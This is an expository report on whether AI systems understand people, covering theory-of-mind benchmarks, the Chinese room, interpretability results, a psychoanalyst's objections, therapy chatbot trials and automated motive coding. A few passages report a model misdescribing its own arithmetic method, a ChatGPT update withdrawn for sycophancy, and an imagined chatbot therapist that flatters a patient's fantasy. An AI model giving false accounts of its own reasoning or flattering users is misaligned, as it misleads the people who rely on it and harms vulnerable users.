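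A later version of the study includes GPT-5, released in August 2025. It answered 98.5 per cent of the awareness questions correctly, but only 64.4 per cent of those about behaviour and 40.0 per cent of those about reasonableness. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each. The model therefore often answered correctly that someone like Mary could not know about the mould, but still answered that it was unreasonable for her to pay. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score on behaviour, 84.1 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest on reasonableness, 65.8 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

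In one example of a wrong answer, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the toolbox held a dangerous snake. The neighbour couldn't have known about the snake. GPT-4o made the same mistake that three-year-olds make about Sally, predicting what someone will do from information that person doesn't have.

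Reminding a model of its own answer about the person's awareness often raises its scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on reasonableness. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2 per cent on reasonableness. So these models can often use a person's belief when reminded of it, but fail to do so unprompted.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a larger gap in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4 per cent on awareness and 28.9 per cent on behaviour. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1 and 38.5 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark, SimpleToM, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers collect and score the answers. It also depends on the test, since Saxena and colleagues found gaps of less than nine points on another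 benchmark, OpenToM, where one model did slightly better on the applied questions. Showing Llama some worked examples raised its SimpleToM score on predicting behaviour to 66.0 per cent but lowered its score on judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0.

Even in these tests, the model reads a finished story, whereas in a conversation it could ask questions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) describes a persuasion game in which the player has to find out what another party knows and wants, then choose what to reveal. People scored 11 per cent higher than o1-preview. When the player was told the other party's preferences at the start, o1-preview did better than people. It could plan, but it was worse than people at finding out what it needed to know, often because it didn't ask.

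A model that scores well on questions about beliefs may still judge blame poorly, which matters for decisions about people. Suppose the friend who cancels dinners has lost her job, and a guest who doesn't know this asks her how work is going. A model might state correctly that he didn't know and still describe him as cruel. Anyone who wants a model to assess conduct should therefore test it on questions about blame.

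### How accurately people read each other

All these characters are invented. Whoever writes a false-belief story supplies the few facts that matter and decides the correct answer in advance. The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to test how well people infer one another's thoughts and feelings, an ability he called empathic accuracy. In the original procedure, a hidden camera records two people waiting together in a room. If they then agree to take part, each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches it again, stopping at the moments the other person marked, and guesses what the other person wrote. Later studies show one recording to many viewers.

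Raters give each guess two points if it matches the written thought, one if it is similar and none if it is different. The score is the percentage of available points earned. If the friend wrote "I was wondering how soon I could leave", a guess that she wanted to change the subject might earn one point.

Ickes estimates that strangers score about 20 per cent on average, and close friends and married couples up to about 35. Hardly anyone scores above 60. Adults who are nearly perfect on the test about Sally and her marble therefore miss most of what a stranger is thinking, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Strangers are harder to read because Sally has only one belief that matters, while a person in a waiting room may be thinking about the conversation, the other person's shoes or an unpaid bill. Friends do better partly because they know things that never come up on the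 recording.

People have low accuracy at reading strangers, which weakens the popular claim in one way, because a machine would not have to be very good to match them. Viewers in these studies also get most of their accuracy from the words and lose relatively little when they can't see the picture. A language model with a transcript would therefore have much of the useful evidence, even without the faces and voices that other software tries to read. But scores on SimpleToM or Kosinski's tasks can't be compared with Ickes's figures, because Mary and Sam are invented characters, so there is no real person's record of their thoughts to check the answers against.

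Tests of emotional intelligence have a similar limit. They score answers against a key, so a high score shows that a model knows what people usually feel in a described situation, but a particular person may feel something different. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81 per cent on five such tests, against a human average of 56 per cent. The human figure came from the studies in which psychologists first validated the tests, not from people tested alongside the models.

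Researchers have begun to use material from real people. *DialToM* (2026) uses natural conversations between humans. The SUITE benchmark, described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model must predict a particular commenter's stance, pick out the evidence and identify the moral reasoning that connects the two. This task is closer to understanding an individual, but a few posts leave out most of someone's life. Forecasting what a particular person will do takes data about that person, which is the idea behind digital twins.

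Ickes's method can't test the claim about the subconscious, because it scores viewers' guesses against what people wrote down about their own thoughts. If the friend envied the other couple without knowing it, a viewer who guessed that would get no points.

### The Chinese room

A model that passed all of these tests, including Ickes's, would have considerable predictive understanding, at least of people and situations like those in the tests. John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* raises the question of whether it would also grasp anyone's reasons. Searle was criticizing claims about a program that answered questions about short stories. In his example, a man in a restaurant gets a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, and some researchers took this to show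 that it understood the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in a story and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by their shapes and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand the story, the questions or his answers. Searle argued that a computer running the program is in the same position, since it too only manipulates symbols according to formal rules. If he is right, running a program can never be enough for understanding.

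The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the slips of paper. According to this reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a person understands English even though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook, did all the work in his head and left the room, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

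This answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, then nothing his activity brings about can understand it. Defenders of the systems reply deny this and suggest that by following the rules he may be running a second mind whose beliefs aren't his, much as a computer can run a program with properties that the computer itself lacks. Intuitions are a poor guide to what memorising such an enormous rulebook would produce, so it matters little that this suggestion sounds extravagant. However, the systems reply shows only that the system might understand, and gives no positive reason to believe that it does.

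Ullman takes a position between the two. He thinks a machine could in principle have any human mental ability, including theory of mind, but that passing the tests wouldn't prove it has one, because how a response came about also matters. We can ignore a recording that plays "have a nice day" whenever a sensor detects a customer, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing. For the same reason, he thinks it is consistent to trust the false-belief task for children but doubt it for language models, which are trained on vastly more text than children encounter.

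### What researchers find inside models

If the process matters, one can try to examine it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can check for particular information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small model on only the written moves of the board game Othello. From its activations they could recover which squares each side held. When they altered the activations to describe a different board, the model's next moves changed to suit that board. This second step matters because a model might contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

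Zhu, Zhang and Wang applied the same approach to beliefs in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They could determine from a model's activations whether a statement was true according to a character in a story, and separately whether it was true in fact. Altering these activations changed how well the model did on theory-of-mind questions. At least some models, then, represent both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, and use these representations to answer questions.

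In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue from findings of this kind that models have something functionally like understanding. They distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it links the different ways one thing can appear, such as a name, a description and a picture of the same bridge. It understands the state of the world when it links such concepts into facts and tracks changes, as with the Othello board. It has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a general procedure that produces them.

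They also think this understanding is very unlike ours, because a model often runs several mechanisms side by side, some principled and some crude. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used. Mixed mechanisms might also explain how a model can pass a subtle test of irony but fail a question about a glass chest.

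None of this would have persuaded Searle, who could reply that a representation of Sally's belief is one more symbol that the Chinese room manipulates without understanding. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that such disputes often come from different ideas of what understanding requires. For a behaviourist, competent performance is enough. A functionalist asks whether the internal states are organised in the right way and play the right causal role. On grounding views, the symbols also need suitable connections to perception, action or the world outside language. The findings about activations are most relevant to the functionalist standard. They are evidence against the idea that a model only matches surface patterns, but they can't show which of the three standards is correct.

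Interpretive understanding seems to require meeting at least the functionalist standard. A system that has it should be able to represent what the friend believes, connect that with her decision to stay at home, and recognise that the decision makes sense given what she knows. Current evidence supports the first ability much better than the last, on which GPT-5 did worse than chance. If understanding also requires feeling some of her shame, as Bailey's humane understanding does, neither a test score nor a map of activations would show that a system understands her.

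## A psychoanalyst's argument that algorithms cannot reach the unconscious

Unlike those tests, psychoanalysis deals with what people can't say about themselves, and some analysts argue that software will never reach it. Aner Govrin of Bar-Ilan University in Israel has made the fullest case. He practises psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud's and looks for feelings and conflicts that patients keep out of their own awareness. In *Beyond the black box*, Govrin (2025) argues that better software would not remove AI's limits, which he calls "structural rather than technical". One of his two main arguments concerns the logic of the unconscious. The other, which is much stronger, concerns what a therapist feels while sitting with a patient.

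### Algorithms as "the new unconscious"

Govrin is answering the slogan that algorithms are the new unconscious, which Knafo (2024) examines in the *American Journal of Psychoanalysis*. As Govrin reports her reasoning, algorithms shape our choices out of sight, like the underwater part of Freud's iceberg, and they "will know us better than we know ourselves". A shopper who opens Amazon and finds just the book she wanted has the uncanny sense that a computer has read a secret wish.

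But an algorithm is hidden in a different way from a repressed wish, which the person resists knowing about. Possati (2020), in *Algorithmic unconscious*, gives two reasons why algorithms are opaque, neither of which involves resistance: companies keep them secret, and the calculations run too fast for anyone to follow. The shopper's experience doesn't show much either, because someone who has bought two books on divorce and is then offered a third probably knows she is thinking about divorce.

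Knafo also presents a demonstration of an AI interpreting a dream beyond its manifest content (the dream as the dreamer tells it). This shows that a program can produce the sort of thing an analyst might say. It is much harder to establish whether the interpretation is correct, as it would be if an analyst had offered it.

Possati's thesis sounds like Knafo's but is more modest. He uses "algorithmic unconscious" to mean that people project their own unconscious onto machines, which change it in turn, not that machines have feelings or moods. Govrin accepts this and gives the example of a developer whose unresolved anxieties about control produce an overzealous security program. The American Psychoanalytic Association's *refractions in the digital mirror* extends the idea to bias in hiring and healthcare software.

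Some of this bias has a more ordinary explanation. A face recognition program may do badly on one group because its developers had few photographs of that group, and they can test this by adding more. The developers' unconscious might still help to explain why none of them noticed the gap. Possati's thesis is compatible with Govrin's, because a program could bear the marks of its developers' repressed wishes without having any wishes itself, as a diary can.

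### Matte-Blanco's two principles

Govrin argues that algorithms are unlike the unconscious, drawing on Ignacio Matte-Blanco, a Chilean psychoanalyst who tried to state Freud's discoveries in symbolic logic. In a 1959 paper, Matte-Blanco proposed that unconscious thinking follows two principles.

The principle of generalisation is that the unconscious treats each thing as a member of a class, that class as part of a wider class, and so on. For example, Peter's father belongs to the class of men who can punish Peter, and that class is part of the wider class of powerful beings in Peter's world. The principle of symmetry is that the unconscious treats any relation as identical with its converse, so wherever R(x, y) holds, it takes R(y, x) to hold as well. In Matte-Blanco's example, John is the father of Peter. Ordinary logic lets us conclude that Peter is the son of John, but according to Matte-Blanco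 the unconscious proceeds as if Peter were also the father of John.

Several of the features that Freud found in dreams then follow, or nearly follow:

- **Timelessness.** If Monday comes before Tuesday, symmetry adds that Tuesday comes before Monday. When the same happens to every pair of moments, nothing is earlier or later than anything else.
- **Identity of part and whole.** If an arm is part of a body, symmetry makes the body part of the arm. Two things that each contain the other must be the same thing. The leg is then identical with the body too, and so with the arm.
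- **Displacement and condensation.** Once the members of a class are interchangeable, a feeling about one can attach itself to another (displacement), or a single figure in a dream can carry the features of several people (condensation).

It is harder to derive why the unconscious tolerates contradiction. Freud observed that two incompatible wishes can be active together in the unconscious without either weakening the other. *A Modal Interpretation of Quantum Spins and Its Application to Freudian Theory* argues that contradiction is itself a relation, so the unconscious treats opposites as identical. This doesn't work as it stands, because contradiction is already symmetrical in ordinary logic. "I love him" and "I don't love him" contradict each other, yet nobody takes the two statements to be the same. Tomic (2020), in *Quantum Computational Psychoanalysis*, gives a better argument, that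 both statements belong to one class and the unconscious doesn't distinguish between members of a class.

Matte-Blanco's unconscious is a way of thinking, unlike the two kinds of unconscious that people usually have in mind. Murtagh (2012), in *Ultrametric Model of Mind, I*, quotes him calling it the "unrepressed unconscious". A person could think this way without hiding anything, so a proof that algorithms cannot think symmetrically would not settle whether they can find a repressed wish.

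### Programming the principles

Govrin infers that algorithms rest on classical logic, preserve asymmetrical relations, run in sequence and cannot violate the principle of non-contradiction. He concludes that condensation and displacement have no algorithmic equivalent.

A beginner could write a program that casts doubt on this. It stores one fact, father(John, Peter), and one rule: for every stored fact father(x, y), add father(y, x). After one pass the program also holds father(Peter, John), so a search for John's father returns "Peter". If the program is given the same rule for "before", along with the days of the week, it can no longer determine which day comes first.

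To generalise, the program needs one more rule, that whatever is true of one member of a class is true of all the others. Suppose it has stored that Peter fears John, that John is an authority figure, and that Peter's boss, Mr Hall, is one too. It now adds that Peter fears Mr Hall, which is displacement. If it has also stored that John has a beard and Mr Hall has a limp, it adds that both men have a beard and a limp, which is at least a crude condensation.

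A program can also store both "Peter loves John" and "Peter does not love John." In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, but a program doesn't have to make that inference. Logicians have designed systems, called paraconsistent logics, that block it.

Govrin could correctly answer that the underlying computer still carries out one ordered step after another, but that doesn't settle what the computer can represent. Neurons also fire in an order and at particular moments, so if ordered steps ruled out timeless content, a brain could not have a timeless unconscious either.

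Researchers have built mathematical models of Matte-Blanco's principles for years. To illustrate condensation, Tomic starts with a blue-eyed government worker and a green-eyed doctor. He treats each attribute as a region of an abstract space where points can be combined in any proportion. One combination is a doctor who works in government and has blue-green eyes. Language models can average the numbers that represent different words, so blending is one of the easiest operations for them.

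Murtagh models symmetry with a tree. He defines the distance between two items by how far up the tree one must go to find a branch that joins them. Distances of this kind obey a stricter rule than ordinary ones:

d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}

If a tree joins Peter's father and Peter's boss at height 1, and his sister joins them at height 2, then the father and the boss are both at distance 2 from the sister, and their distance from her does not distinguish them. Murtagh builds such trees from written text by hierarchical clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the most similar items. A computer can therefore easily handle the mathematics of what Matte-Blanco described.

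None of this gives the program an unconscious. It stores "Peter fears Mr Hall" as a line in a file, without feeling any fear. Govrin has much better reasons for thinking that machines lack an unconscious, and these don't depend on Matte-Blanco. He argues that the human unconscious is rooted in a body with drives, takes shape through early attachments and pursues aims of its own. His conclusion is probably right about present systems. But he also allows that embodied AI, emotion recognition or quantum computing might overcome some of the limits he describes, which is hard to reconcile with calling them structural.

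### Disputes about the model

Govrin acknowledges that some critics of Matte-Blanco object that symmetrical logic leads to paradoxes. For example, if Monday comes before Tuesday and Tuesday comes before Monday, then by the usual rules for "before", Monday comes before itself. Dropping those rules would avoid the paradox, but they give "before" its meaning, so it would then be unclear what the unconscious is thinking about the two days. Govrin cites Eric Rayner's *Unconscious Logic* for this criticism. The book is an introduction to Matte-Blanco's theory, and Rayner also wrote the foreword to Matte-Blanco's main book, so the criticism comes from sympathisers as well as opponents.

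Defenders can reply that nobody thinks in pure symmetry. Goldreich (2025), in *Fearful symmetry in altered states*, explains that for Matte-Blanco, every mental state mixes the symmetrical and asymmetrical modes in some proportion. A dream may treat your father and your boss as the same person but still put him and you in separate chairs. This makes the theory more believable, but it weakens Govrin's use of it, because a mind that is partly asymmetrical differs from an algorithm less sharply than his argument requires.

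Analysts have not settled how different the two modes are. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, find two views of what Freud called primary process, the dreamlike thinking that Matte-Blanco set out to formalise. Some treat it as different in kind from ordinary thought, while others see it as a less differentiated form of the same underlying organisation. Govrin's argument requires the first view.

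His other critics question whether the theory has an empirical basis. He cites Thomas Ogden, and Robert Stolorow with George Atwood, as suggesting that the unconscious is better understood as something dynamic and embodied that arises between people. Oddly, this is close to the view Govrin relies on when he discusses therapy.

### Detecting an unconscious without having one

Even if machines never have an unconscious, they might still detect ours, as the calendar program might detect the pattern in the friend's headaches. Matte-Blanco used ordinary asymmetrical reasoning to work out the rules of symmetrical thinking from what his patients said and did, and he expressed those rules in symbolic logic.

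He also held that no one observes the symmetrical mode directly ("Symmetrical being alone is not observable in man", as Murtagh quotes him). It reaches us through words, which translate it into asymmetrical terms. An analyst therefore works from the translation, and a program with a transcript has much of the same text. If Peter describes a mild remark by Mr Hall in the phrases he once used about his father's rages, the analyst or the program might notice the repetition.

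Govrin concedes much of this later in his paper. He writes that AI may identify shifts in mood or speech that escape human observation, and that algorithms can predict depressive episodes from phone use and language. Language models can also score written stories for motives that the writers are thought to be unable to report. Govrin might rightly object that a statistical signal of depression is very different from a repressed wish. But that objection concerns how good the detection is, and we can't determine that from Matte-Blanco's logic.

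Some who share Govrin's conclusion defend it differently. *The Humanistic Basis of Psychoanalytic Practice* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of the American Psychoanalytic Association*, concedes that language models can simulate interpretations and formulations (therapists' accounts of what is driving a patient), but argues that they lack the human foundation of the practice.

### The therapist's feelings as evidence

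Countertransference means the feelings a patient arouses in a therapist. Freud regarded it mainly as an obstacle, a sign that the analyst had unresolved emotional conflicts of his own. In 1950 the analyst Paula Heimann argued that analysts could also use these feelings to understand the patient, and many therapists now do.

In Govrin's example, a patient can't acknowledge his own anger. He arrives late, corrects the therapist's wording and forgets to pay (details invented for this report), and the therapist becomes irritated. When a patient unconsciously induces in someone else a feeling he can't bear to recognise in himself, analysts call it projective identification. The therapist notices her irritation and asks whether it comes from her own life or from the patient. If it comes from him, she learns something he couldn't have told her. A program feels no irritation, so on Govrin's account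 it never learns what the patient conveys in this way.

This argument fills a gap in Matte-Blanco's logic, because countertransference would give human beings an indirect way to reach the unconscious that machines lack. It requires only that therapists have feelings and programs don't, not that the unconscious follows any special logic.

The argument still has a weak point, because whatever irritated the therapist was something the patient did, such as arriving late or correcting her. A program could in principle register the same behaviour and predict that most people would find it irritating, so it would have the information without the feeling. A defender can say that the feeling sums up hundreds of tiny cues of tone and timing that no one has listed and that a transcript leaves out. This seems plausible, and it means the therapist detects more than a program for now, but it doesn't show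 that only a person could detect those cues.

Govrin goes further and holds that therapy needs two bodies in a shared space, with attuned breathing, gaze and posture. If so, much human therapy falls short too. In the issue of the *American Journal of Psychoanalysis* that carried Knafo's article, Sheldon Itzkowitz describes an analysis that ran entirely online for a year and a half before he and the patient met in person. In the same issue, Leora Trub argues that colleagues who kept working online after the pandemic are playing down what they have lost. Analysts thus disagree about how much the body matters even when no AI is involved.

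### Rebecca and the imagined chatbot

Govrin illustrates the argument with Rebecca, a 29-year-old graphic designer who came to him for therapy after her fourth failed relationship. She copied his appearance, speech and mannerisms, and sent him gifts and a stream of emails. He found himself withdrawing, and his mind grew foggy in sessions. Through supervision and reflection, he came to see this as a defence against being consumed by her. The breakthrough came when he told her that they both had difficulty making room for two separate people. After that, she began to experience him as connected to her but separate.

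He then imagines Rebecca with an AI therapist. It is always available, thanks her for her compliments, and treats her mimicry as a sign of progress. Because it has no separate self to defend, she never meets any resistance. It becomes the perfect partner for her fantasy of fusion and leaves her less equipped for relationships with people.

The first half of this story supports the argument less than it seems to. The gifts, emails and imitation were all visible, and someone reading the case notes might have suspected a problem with boundaries from those alone. Through his fogginess, Govrin learned how it felt to be treated this way, and Rebecca's former partners may have felt the same. But he first responded to the feeling by withdrawing, and he needed supervision to work out what it meant, so the feeling only prompted a hypothesis.

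The second half is hypothetical, which Govrin lists among the limits of his paper. He wonders whether his pessimism reflects "a fundamental lack of imagination", and adds that an AI might offer Rebecca just the kind of containment she needs, or spot patterns that a human being would miss. Some of the faults he predicts come from product design. A developer could limit a chatbot to two sessions a week, have it leave silences, and instruct it to ask about the compliments.

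But companies may have little reason to do that. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering and agreeable, so the machine Govrin imagines is not far-fetched. He also fears that patients will learn to tidy their feelings into a form that software handles well. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same people disclose to a chatbot and to a therapist.

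### How accurate is countertransference?

The argument requires therapists' feelings to be good evidence about patients, and Govrin's case doesn't establish that. In a 2005 study, Ephi Betan and colleagues had 181 psychiatrists and psychologists describe one of their patients and their own reactions to that patient. The reactions fell into patterns that went with particular kinds of personality problem. Clinicians treating narcissistic patients, for instance, tended to report resentment, dread and feeling criticised. The therapist's theoretical school made little difference, so the patterns weren't just a result of analysts finding what they expected.

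This suggests that countertransference carries some information. However, the same clinician both described the patient and reported their own feelings, and a therapist who resents a patient may be more likely to see him as narcissistic. Independent diagnoses would have made the test stronger.

Research on outcomes gives another reason for caution. Jeffrey Hayes and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2018 and found that countertransference reactions correlated with slightly worse results for patients (−0.16), while therapists' skill in managing those reactions correlated with better ones (0.39). These figures fit both Govrin's view that the feeling is useful only to a therapist who can reflect on it and Freud's view that it mostly gets in the way. Neither study has therapists write down what a feeling has told them about a patient and then checks the inference against independent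 evidence. Such a check would be hard for a repressed wish, but possible for a concealed drinking problem or a plan to leave a marriage.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Rabeyron (2025) is more open than Govrin to the idea of an AI psychoanalyst, and observes in *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* that many people already use AI systems as confidants. Several trials have measured whether doing so helps.

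In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they built on a language model and trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and gave half of them Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among the depressed participants, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it, a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more in the Therabot group. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with a human therapist.

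These are large effects, but people on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of what Therabot said from the effects of attention and hope. An earlier trial, which Govrin cites, used a better control. Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults two weeks with either Woebot, a chatbot with largely scripted replies, or an electronic book about depression. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, and anxiety fell in both.

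Liana Spytska (2025) randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones to either a chatbot called Friend or hour-long sessions with a therapist three times a week. Anxiety on a standard clinical scale fell by 30 per cent with the chatbot and 45 per cent with the therapists. The women in therapy also had regular appointments with another person, so the extra benefit may not have come from being better understood.

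These trials count against any blanket claim that a program can't help someone in distress. They have little bearing on Govrin's narrower claim, since the programs mostly used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on current thoughts and habits, and the researchers measured symptoms over weeks. Relief also doesn't show that the program understood anybody, because an antidepressant can relieve depression too, as can a book whose author has never heard of the patient.

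### Feeling understood and being understood

Other experiments vary who people believe they are talking to. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation, then sent them a reply written by either an AI or another person. The replies were labelled as coming from an AI or a person, and some of the labels were false. Participants felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the label by using only AI replies. People judged the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a human.

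The reply fitted the person's situation equally well under either label. In Rubin's studies, the gap between the labels was widest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense because "I feel for you" is true only if the writer feels something. However, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that outside judges rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when the judges knew which were which. The author may have mattered less to these judges because they were reading about other people's troubles.

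A feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence of being understood, as ELIZA's users had already found. This is also true of therapy between people. In a pooled analysis by Robert Elliott and colleagues (2011), clients' ratings of their therapist's empathy predicted how well treatment went (a correlation of about 0.3). Therapists' scores on tests of how accurately they could tell what clients were thinking had almost no relation to the outcome, although only a handful of studies used these tests. Clients seem to benefit from feeling understood whether or not the therapist understands them accurately.

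Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy. The AI was better than the human respondents at identifying the emotions participants had reported, which is some evidence of real predictive understanding. But the researchers, like Ickes, scored the guesses against participants' own reports, so they did not test understanding of the unconscious.

Rebecca would be especially hard to assess with such measures. If Govrin is right about her, she would have given the chatbot excellent ratings, and those ratings would have been part of the problem. To find out whether it had helped her, a researcher would have to see how her fifth relationship went.

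## Language models that score unconscious motives in written stories

It is hard to test whether a program could detect something that Rebecca can't report, because nobody has a record of her unconscious to check the program's answers against. Some personality psychologists believe they have something close to one. They ask people to make up stories, then score the stories for needs that, in their view, the writers cannot report. Language models now do this scoring too, and this is the most direct test so far of whether algorithms can detect what people cannot say about themselves.

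Psychologists call these needs implicit motives, and they mostly study three: the need for power, which is a concern with having an impact on other people; the need for achievement, with doing well by some standard of excellence; and the need for affiliation, with close, friendly relationships. In this theory, the needs work without the person noticing, but they don't have to be repressed, so they are closer to the cognitive unconscious than to Freud's unconscious.

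### How the Picture Story Exercise works

The psychologists David McClelland and John Atkinson developed the method now called the Picture Story Exercise around 1950. They assumed that people can't observe much of what drives them, as Nisbett and Wilson later argued. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) explains how to run the exercise. Participants look at a picture for 10 to 15 seconds. After it disappears, they have about five minutes to write a story about who the people are, what they want and how things turn out. A common set of six pictures includes a ship's captain, a couple by a river, two trapeze artists and a nightclub scene.

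The pictures have to be ambiguous. If one boxer is punching another in the face, almost everyone writes about a fight, so the stories don't distinguish between people. If a boxer is staring into space, one person may write about a knockout, another about a break in training, and a third about the evening he will spend with his sweetheart.

Trained coders then score the stories sentence by sentence, usually with a 1994 manual by the psychologist David Winter. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* summarises two of the manual's categories, power and affiliation. A sentence counts towards power if, for example, a character acts forcefully on someone, tries to persuade or impress people, or gives unsolicited advice. It counts towards affiliation if a character feels warmly towards someone, is sad about a separation, looks after someone or enjoys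 their company. Coders add up the sentences for each motive, and researchers adjust the totals for story length.

In *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions*, participants wrote an average of 919 words about eight pictures, and their stories contained only about five instances of power imagery. The standard deviation was 2.9, so misreading one sentence would change a person's score by about a third of a standard deviation. Coding one person's stories takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, and two coders usually do it independently. Researchers have tried to automate the work since the 1960s, at first by counting particular words. This mostly failed because the imagery depends on how words combine. For example, "push" suggests power when someone pushes a rival, but not when they push a pram.

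### The sentence about skating

In one of the manual's practice sentences, the narrator and a woman laugh as they remember skating on the Charles, a river in Boston, and the time she pushed the narrator through the ice. Their laugh then fades "in the murky waters of the river that could no longer freeze over". The manual scores the sentence for affiliation, presumably because they share a fond memory, and for power, presumably because the push was forceful.

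The linguist Hiram Ring gave this sentence to three models. He built one of them, ELECTRA, with two psychologists, and Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) describe it. The second is the Automated Motive Coder, which Brede, in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, presents as comparable in accuracy to expert coders. The third is a version of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, that Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, trained for the task. Each model estimates the probability that a sentence contains each motive, and Ring counted anything above 0.5 as a positive score. Ring (2026), in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, reports these probabilities:

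| Model | Affiliation | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's score | yes | yes | no |
| ELECTRA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Automated Motive Coder | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Only ELECTRA matched the manual. The Automated Motive Coder detected the motive in the push but not the one in the friendship. RoBERTa gave some weight to both motives but reached the threshold for neither, so a psychologist using its yes-or-no scores would conclude that the sentence contained no motive.

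### How closely the models match human coders

RoBERTa does much better at scoring all of a person's stories together than at scoring this sentence. Nilsson and colleagues trained it on 85,028 sentences from German stories that experts had already coded and the researchers translated into English. The collection these stories came from has since grown to 183,415 sentences by 4,570 people, according to *Database of Expert-Coded German PSE Stories* by Schönbrodt, Hagemeyer and colleagues. The researchers kept some participants' stories out of the training data and compared the model's total for each of these people with the human coders' total. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation.

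Their *Supplemental Material* compares this with the agreement between human coders in earlier studies, which averaged 0.81, 0.75 and 0.82. The model therefore seems to do at least as well as a second person would. The comparison is loose, though, because the human figures come from only a few studies with different stories and pictures.

Nilsson and colleagues also used the model to rescore stories from two classic experiments that tried to arouse a motive. In 1949 McClelland and colleagues told some students that a set of tests measured their intelligence and leadership, and told others that the tests were only a trial run. The first group then wrote stories with more achievement imagery. In 2004 Schultheiss and colleagues showed people part of either *The Godfather Part II*, to arouse the need for power, or *The Bridges of Madison County*, to arouse the need for affiliation. The model's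 scores reproduced the original effects.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because McClelland derived his scoring rules from experiments like the first one, so a model that had learned the rules should reproduce the result. The motives in these experiments may also have been conscious, since a student who believes a test measures his intelligence surely knows he wants to do well.

The best evidence for the model comes from sentences on which it strongly disagreed with the original coders. Nilsson and colleagues had three new coders score these sentences, and the new coders agreed with the model in 85 per cent of cases. Many of the disagreements probably came from slips by tired humans. But the coders also disagreed among themselves in ways that can't all be slips. For example, whether an election is about power or about winning seems to depend on how one reads the manual. Two sentences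 described presidential candidates in a "duel". Two of the three new coders scored them for power, but the model put the probability of power at 5 per cent for one and 1 per cent for the other.

All three models did worse in Ring's larger comparison, which correlated their scores with expert scores on 1,358 sentences from the manual's training material. ELECTRA reached 0.86 for achievement, 0.78 for power and 0.77 for affiliation. The other two models ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. The abstract by Pang, Ring and Huang describes ELECTRA's correlations on this material a little more favorably, as "over or near .85".

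These figures don't contradict Nilsson and colleagues, because Ring compared scores for single sentences and Nilsson's team compared scores for people. For single sentences, the team's correlations were only 0.67 to 0.74. A model that misses the power motive in one sentence and wrongly scores it in another can still give the writer the right total.

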